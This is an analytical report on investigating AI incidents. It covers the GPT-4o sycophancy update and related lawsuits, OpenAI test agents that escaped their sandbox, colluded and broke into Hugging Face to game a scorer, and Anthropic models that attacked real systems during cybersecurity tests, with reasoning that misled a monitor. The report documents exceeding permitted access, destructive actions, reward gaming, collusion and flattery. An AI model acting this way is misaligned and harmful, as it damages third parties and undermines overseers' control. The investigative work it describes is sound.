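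The update may not count as an incident. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health but described no particular person who was harmed, so by OpenAI's account the update would fit the AI Incident Database's definition but not the OECD's. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count harm that one model spreads over many people, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Recording the update as a single database entry would make it look no bigger than one wrong answer to one person, while recording each bad conversation separately could create more entries than all other incidents in the database combined.

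### One harmful reply in 100,000

To take invented figures, suppose a model gives a seriously harmful reply in one out of every 100,000 conversations, and people have 100 million conversations with it a day. It would then give 1,000 seriously harmful replies a day, or about 42 an hour.

Each of those 1,000 people sees one bad conversation. If one in a hundred complains, there will be ten complaints a day, perhaps to the company, a doctor or a newspaper in different countries. Any one of them could also have come from a model that fails once in a billion conversations, because a single report doesn't include how many conversations went well. If the rate before an update was one in 200,000, then 500 of the day's 1,000 harmful replies would have happened without the update, and nobody could tell from a single report whether the update caused the reply it describes.

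The same arithmetic explains how a small trial can miss a serious fault. A trial of 100,000 conversations would be expected to produce one harmful reply, with more than a one-in-three chance of producing none. To detect that the rate had doubled to this level, a company would need roughly 2.4 million conversations with each version. It could then expect 12 harmful replies from the old version and 24 from the new, a difference just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

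At 100 million conversations a day, the developer would have about 2.4 million in 35 minutes, enough to see a pattern that no user or regulator can. But it still has to recognise the harmful replies. An automated filter that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, which would hide the 1,000 real cases.

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that developers may be able to learn of some diffuse harms only through reports from the people affected. This is a problem for detecting sycophancy, because someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may be especially unlikely to report it.

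Users noticed the flattery within days of the April update because it was so common. Rarer and more serious effects are harder to see. The critical blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The blogger believed that this had been going on for some time and that the update made it much worse, and wanted to know how often it happened. OpenAI gave no figure in either of its accounts.

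### What the lawsuits have brought out

Courts can demand records a company would prefer to keep private. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o cultivated a sycophantic dependence in their son and encouraged his suicide (Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). He had started using ChatGPT in September 2024, so their case concerns GPT-4o's general design, not just the April update.

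According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. If a court accepts these figures, they would show how the danger to one person grew over months while the company's own software was registering it, which OpenAI's review of the update did not show. But these are allegations the family made at the start of the case, before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

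OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and blames what it calls the teenager's misuse of it. It says that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively, and that he told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11, years before he used it. The fuller logs that OpenAI submitted to the court are sealed (Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*), so the public cannot check either side's selection from the conversations.

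Other families have since sued. A motion to coordinate the California cases described eight, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). By early February 2026, a San Francisco judge had agreed to coordinate 12 suits but paused them until a trial judge could take over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)).

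By December there were 33 suits, according to the local news site The San Francisco Focal (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because OpenAI argues that the strict rules on defective products don't apply to a service. The court does not appear to have set a trial date, and the suits do not appear to have made public any internal records about how OpenAI trained or tested GPT-4o.

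The pace is slow partly because a court has to decide what caused each harm. A man killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions, and the two estates sued separately. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the son's case because the mother's was already before a state court. The judge refused in April 2026, partly because whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

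State governments can address the pattern more directly. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

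A copyright dispute shows how much data a court can make an AI company hand over. In January 2026, a judge ruled that OpenAI must produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. The company had wanted to search them for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the matches, but the court held that the unrelated conversations were relevant too (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). An investigator of diffuse harm would need an unfiltered sample like this. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a harmful reply, 20 million logs would include about 200 such replies, enough for a fair estimate of the rate. The plaintiffs requested the logs for a different purpose, though, and because the logs are anonymised, nobody could find out what happened to the users afterwards.

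The other case followed a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account in June 2025 for violent content without telling the police, and the attacker had opened a second one. Victims and witnesses allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI says the team's head was not involved in the decision and that public relations played no part in it (NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). On 3 December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's conversations sealed and ordered most redactions in the complaints removed by 8 December (Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026)).

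Documents and sworn testimony could settle who overruled whom, if anyone did. In its review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI provided neither and wrote only that "we" decided to launch. But it did explain the training and admit a mistake within a week. Its lawyers would probably not have allowed this once families had sued over deaths. Fear of punishment probably discourages openness in AI, as it does in aviation.

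OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026. A woman with epilepsy had died the day before, and when her parents sued OpenAI over her death, a company spokesman pointed out that she had used a model since discontinued (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). Any verdict on GPT-4o will therefore come too late to change that model for most users, but a finding about how OpenAI weighs user ratings against its testers' doubts would still matter for later models.

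## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident had one main victim and a definite date, unlike the flattering ChatGPT update, which had affected a vast number of private conversations. The attack also left an enormous written record, and OpenAI let outsiders study part of it. The case therefore shows what an investigation of AI agents can establish under fairly good conditions.

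OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July some of them began to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. They also reached the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out two days later. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

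Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. OpenAI did not look closely at its agents until after an alert on 19 July, when it found login credentials for Hugging Face among their files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that it had come across OpenAI's name in its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July in a post that it later updated as it learned more (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to discover that its own test was responsible, and it needed Hugging Face's records to be sure.

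### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble before July. The table shows the main ones that OpenAI describes in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at about this time |
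| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test probed the internal network and exchanged messages | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents made an internal system fail | Staff found the intrusion, took the system offline and revoked the agents' access |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |

The leaders of the July response either didn't know about the messages or didn't see why they mattered, although other staff had come across them in May and June. The response team repaired the flaw that the agents had exploited, and rebuilding the system happened to erase the messages. Two days later, agents had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI had treated the failure as a software weakness, but it was also evidence of how its agents behaved.

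OpenAI now accepts that it missed chances. Its technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, a line that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the report, says that they "should" have.

Reporting the events of May and June as near misses might have helped, and Hugging Face would have had the most to gain. On 13 May an agent used somebody's publicly exposed Hugging Face login, and on 26 May agents used six more to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack. Still, if Hugging Face had known that OpenAI's agents had been using its users' logins, it would probably have asked OpenAI about the July intrusion straight away, and the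 two companies could have compared records days earlier.

A reporting duty might also have helped inside OpenAI. Whoever decided on 27 June to let the test continue would have had to explain the decision to someone outside the team, and their report could have reached the people who handled the failure a week later. But a reporting duty only helps if somebody recognises a near miss. The agents' notes in May were about missing files, and a busy engineer could easily have thought them odd but unimportant.

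In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had published a more general warning, a collection of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had contributed information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The collection did not prompt OpenAI to stop its test on 27 June.

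### Three investigators, six days

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published the questions it thought an independent inquiry into such an incident should answer. It wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the causes. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

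The inquiry that OpenAI agreed to the next day was much smaller. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

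*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists seven questions that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how far they collaborated, and whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

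The investigators had two main sources, both from OpenAI. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its complete chain of thought. To check how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. They estimated that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many of the transcripts had small gaps.

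### Why the agents attacked

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

Many of the agents had a task they couldn't complete as instructed. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw can't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The lower figure may mean that models sometimes retrieved the right flag by a route the developers hadn't planned.

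Either way, the impossible tasks look like an important contributing factor. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of that gap could arise because agents worked longer on hard tasks and had more time to find the board, but that too results from giving a persistent agent a task it can't finish and no acceptable way to stop.

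Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they did not simply submit it. Much of their later activity was aimed at getting around that check, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score from the start without attacking Hugging Face.

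The conclusion about motive rests largely on the agents' private written reasoning, which may not reflect their actual reasons for acting. The investigators could check that reasoning against the agents' messages, because an agent that wanted others to search for something had to tell them what it was looking for.

The agents' reasoning also shows that many recognized that the attack was outside their task and wrong. OpenAI quotes one that objected to harming a real company's systems and then carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to join. Besides OpenAI's instructions, the agents received requests from hundreds of other agents, and most did not reliably treat these requests as having less authority. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training agents to collaborate in other settings could explain this, but the investigators were not allowed to pursue that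 possibility.

### What the agreement left out

The seven questions covered only part of METR's own list, and the access that the investigators had was narrower still.

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, most with small gaps |
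| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
| Retraining without suspect data, to test its influence | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The limit excluded the events of May, when OpenAI's staff first had a chance to notice the behaviour, and those of 14 to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. An inquiry that examines events only from just before an accident can describe the accident well, but it will find few of the management failures behind it. Most of the NTSB's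 findings about the Potomac collision concerned decisions made months or years earlier.

Several important subjects were out of scope regardless of date. The investigators could not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, or whether the planned remedies were adequate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the source of the three-part scheme described earlier, helps to show what these limits left out. The investigators learned a good deal about the agents' surroundings, such as the impossible tasks, and about errors in reasoning, such as the mistaken belief about the scorer, but little about factors inside the system, which probably matter most for the next model.

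OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public. The investigators' private draft quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. To keep redactions from making the report misleading, the two sides had agreed that the investigators could state at the top whether important information was missing. The investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. This safeguard is sensible, but readers must rely on the investigators' judgement about what is important.

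The investigators also knew that they depended on an invitation. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that a report too unwelcome to OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this concern had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this concern because airlines can't refuse its investigations. This difference is one reason people have called for a federal investigator of AI incidents.

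Lastly, the investigators couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had put it in restricted storage after the attack. This was a reasonable precaution against another break-in, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. The investigators could have repeated a task with one condition changed, for example by telling the agent that the task might be impossible, and seen whether it still looked for other agents. As it was, they could describe what happened but could hardly test why. OpenAI has kept the model, so a later inquiry could still run these experiments.

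### Using a participant to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long, tokens being the word fragments a model processes. If they averaged three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for one transcript and nearly 200,000 hours, about a century of full-time work, for all 1,300. The three people doing the work had six days, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI.

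Wijk and colleagues had agents analyse the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and picked out short passages for the investigators to read. Some of the analysis was wrong, and some errors went unnoticed for a while. The investigators also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worried that its summaries made deceptive behaviour look more innocent than it was, or made those agents seem more impressive and better organised than they were.

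They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. It had just cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity, and it was now reading long records of agents urging one another to cooperate.

This weakens some findings more than others. The number of agents on the board and the timing of the attack are fairly reliable, because they come from counts and searches that people could check. General impressions of the agents' attitudes are much less reliable, because the model chose many of the examples. Using another developer's model as a second reader would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, although models trained in similar ways may miss the same things. A better test would be to have people read a small random sample of transcripts in full and compare their notes with the model's, but at 150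 hours per transcript, even ten would have taken far longer than the investigators had.

Wijk and colleagues report that agents had also altered small parts of some transcripts, although OpenAI observed no alteration that affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

### How the findings changed with more data

For the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for what it called "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". Transcripts chosen this way will come mostly from agents that joined the attack, so they can't show how many others read the messages and stayed out. The investigators pointed out problems with the data in their first two drafts, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back.

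On the second visit, the investigators estimated the times of the agents' actions, which the transcripts did not record. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. These let the investigators estimate much more reliably how many agents had joined the attack and how quickly.

With more data, the investigators also corrected a basic misunderstanding. "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly in the agents' messages, and they had taken it for a stage of a large project. On the third visit, they learned that it was usually the name of one agent, which had assigned work to hundreds of others. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, they would have had a poorer sample and misread the role of one of the main organisers.

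Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI for this openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had been less open after the sycophantic update, when no outsider examined anything. But OpenAI decided each time whether to provide more, and it could have stopped after the first visit.

### Three accounts of one attack

OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to confirm it, so their work doesn't verify what OpenAI says about May, training or the response. OpenAI did engage outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

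OpenAI's investigation of training went well beyond what the outsiders could study. It searched old transcripts and found that attempts to probe computer systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also increased. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, but found a way to copy the original and received a high score. OpenAI believes that agents first learned to communicate without permission by generalising from training in which they were allowed to work together.

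This explanation is more specific than the company's account of GPT-4o's flattery, and it would explain why the agents looked for one another so readily. But it is still based on what happened to increase during training. Retraining a model without the suspect tasks, as METR suggests, would be a much stronger test. An anonymous outsider's view of the curves is also limited because OpenAI wrote the monitoring software that produced them and tuned it to behaviour it already knew about.

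OpenAI and the investigators also disagree about the aim of the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and OpenAI's shorter summary partly supports this view, reporting that many agents continued the attack after they had the right flag. The aim matters for prevention, because moving the answers somewhere safer would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and is worried about how it will be graded. Explaining the grading, or rewarding agents that report an impossible task, would do more.

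The accounts also differ on some details. OpenAI counts 14 Hugging Face logins that an agent found on 10 July and shared, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. The critical essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. This is fair of the technical report, but the summary published with it contains many quotations.

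Hugging Face could see what the intruders did to its systems but not why. It counted about 17,600 actions. Dubach, who followed the companies' revisions on his website, reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the actions had lasted. The campaign took about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face. The company also softened its statement about answer keys. OpenAI later added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services.

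Hugging Face's logs place the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July (Dubach). OpenAI's transcripts were far better evidence of why the agents acted, but they had no times for individual actions, so Hugging Face's logs were the more precise record of when things happened. Uber's test car similarly had two recorders, which let the NTSB check one company's data against another's. A full investigation of an attack by agents would need both sets of records from the start. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" after the attack (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026), but that leaves open whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack to anyone.

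### Remedies and training pauses

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down work on the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). It had also paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the new safeguards.

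The software that the agents had exploited needed urgent repair, but such repairs can achieve little alone. In early July, OpenAI closed one route and its agents soon found another. Its more ambitious changes to training are meant to make models stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken, distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and stay within their original task for longer. These changes address the causes OpenAI identified, but the company will have to establish again with each new model that they work.

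The changes to who must act, and how fast, could outlast any particular model. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June staff understood fairly well what the agents were doing and advised that the test could go on. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have expected them to pause it if the monitor had rated the alert as serious enough.

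OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI developed the monitor further after the attack, when it could learn from the agents' transcripts, and the monitor might do less well against new behaviour. It would also help little if later models stopped writing out their reasoning.

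In early results from its own experiments, OpenAI also found that agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they had the standing instructions and software of its commercial products. An outside investigator with access to the main model could have checked this finding. OpenAI had left these instructions and software out of its tests. Filters that refuse hacking requests would have prevented the tests from measuring hacking ability, but an instruction to stay within the permitted systems might not have.

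### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its lessons, an agent in another of its training runs got around the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models.

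The escape shows that the July remedies did not reliably contain agents, though they may still have helped. If OpenAI's monitoring had improved, the company could have discovered more escapes even if fewer occurred. To tell whether the remedies helped, an outsider would need to know how many agents OpenAI had run, how many tried to get out and how many its controls stopped. NHTSA needed Tesla's mileage for the same reason when it tried to judge the Autopilot recall.

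OpenAI's reaction is better evidence of learning. In June its staff let a test continue after finding agents exchanging messages and probing the network. In September it stopped the run and then paused similar work across its most capable models, although the reported harm was much smaller than in July. OpenAI had become quicker to stop tests, but its agents were still finding ways out.

A pause can't change what a model has learned, however. If training continues to reward agents for finding unexpected routes to a result, repairing particular systems will keep leaving other routes for them to find. OpenAI identified this problem in its own review, but the outside investigators could not examine it. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published since then in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning that may be the last. Outsiders were able to test OpenAI's internal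 monitoring. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and had found several new weaknesses.

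## Break-ins during safety tests at Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave other developers good reason to check their own tests. Anthropic began checking on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It contacted the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

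The models had been trying to break into a fictional target's computers and retrieve a hidden flag. Irregular, a firm that builds such exercises for AI developers, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

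In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which happened in January. The table also includes the attack on Hugging Face and a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

| Model | Who ran the test | When it happened (2026) | When the tester found out | Who disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Anthropic, with Irregular | January | August | Anthropic, September |
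| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, with Irregular | April or later | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with Irregular | April or later | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Anthropic, with Irregular | Probably June | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | OpenAI, 21 July |
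| Claude Mythos 5 | UK AI Security Institute | By 4 August | By 4 August | The institute, 4 August |

Anthropic has said only that the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July date from April. The June date is inferred from a mention of that month in the internal model's written reasoning.

The most serious damage that Anthropic reported in July came from Opus 4.7. In four runs it attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It took login credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used one security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database. The internal model broke into one company's systems, then identified the company as real and stopped. In January, Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to someone's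 system, changed settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of a news report.

The UK institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8% of runs). Anthropic's July search found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may never have had a working internet connection, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model with internet access misuses it. METR (2026) also scanned its own tests and reported in August that it had no evidence of agents hacking anyone outside them.

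### A second search and a revised explanation

The AI agent Anthropic used for its July search missed a set of transcripts, including those of the January incident. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that the review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

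One Claude model's written reasoning can mislead another Claude model that reviews it. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, also built on Claude, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An agent's chain of thought is often an investigator's best evidence of why it acted, but in this case it made the monitor much worse at detecting the harm.

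In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which it said had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulations. It withdrew that explanation in September and now thinks the models were reckless and showed "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

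Anthropic also became less optimistic about its newest model, an internal one. In July it had been somewhat reassured that the model stopped by itself. Researchers later restarted the model many times from the point where it had recognised the real company, and it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would have a 57% chance of continuing after 100. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

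The July account was still worth publishing because the victims could use it to repair their systems and other developers could learn from it what to look for. Neither group needed a correct explanation of why the models acted as they did. Similarly, the NTSB issued urgent advice on the Potomac helicopter route long before it determined the causes of the collision.

### Three kinds of factor, applied to Mythos 5

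*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, presents a more careful way to look for causes, a three-part scheme adapted from methods used in aviation to study human error.

System factors belong to the agent wherever people use it. They include its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its standing instructions, and its "scaffolding", the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could find. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act. They lead most directly to the harm, and system and contextual factors make them more likely.

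A factor can fit more than one group. For instance, a badly designed reward is part of the system but also defines the task. Under the framework, such a factor should go where it is most useful for finding a remedy.

Mythos 5 is the best Anthropic case to try this on, because the company studied it in depth and published the transcript. The open internet connection is the obvious contextual factor, and Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened without it. The instructions made matters worse by stating that there was no internet access, which gave the model a reason to take real websites for imitations, and by setting no limits on where it could look for the flag. Materials in the exercise also pointed the model towards publishing a package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

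Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended that solution. It also hasn't explained how the misunderstanding with Irregular arose or who should have checked the connection, and we can't tell from public evidence. Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

The remedies for these factors should work for any model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to block the internet by default, check the block before every test and confirm that each exercise has a solution. Instructions must state what is off limits as a command ("You should not access the internet"), not a description. Testers must also monitor runs as they happen. Previously, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from most tests, after the runs had ended.

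System factors are harder to establish. Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it now says it was a mistake to leave out exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. It chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

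To measure the effect, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 in simulations, compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack included no such experiment. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but it can't show whether they would have prevented this attack.

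The third group, cognitive errors, starts with errors of observation. The model did notice signs that its surroundings were real, but it failed more clearly at understanding them. It once wrote that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet", then decided one action later that it was probably in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its actions.

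The model's decisions were even worse. Anthropic restarted the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the internet might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of cases with or without the added signs. Only telling it outright that it was on the public internet always stopped it from using that route. A reminder to stay within the exercise worked 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The model made no comparable error in carrying out its plan, which succeeded after about 1,400 actions.

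Nobody has established whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. It contradicted itself when questioned, and measurements of its internal activity only weakly suggest doubts that it didn't write down. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions. The framework defines a cognitive error as a visible flaw in behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind, so an investigator can record that the model misread the evidence without deciding what it believed.

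Anthropic has also tested later models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. All three rates are probably inflated because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also did these things only when they said, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

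### Which records to keep

Anthropic could run these experiments because it still had the models and the complete transcripts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the records that would make such experiments possible in other cases. It separates what a company should include in every incident report from more sensitive material that the company should keep and show to investigators on request.

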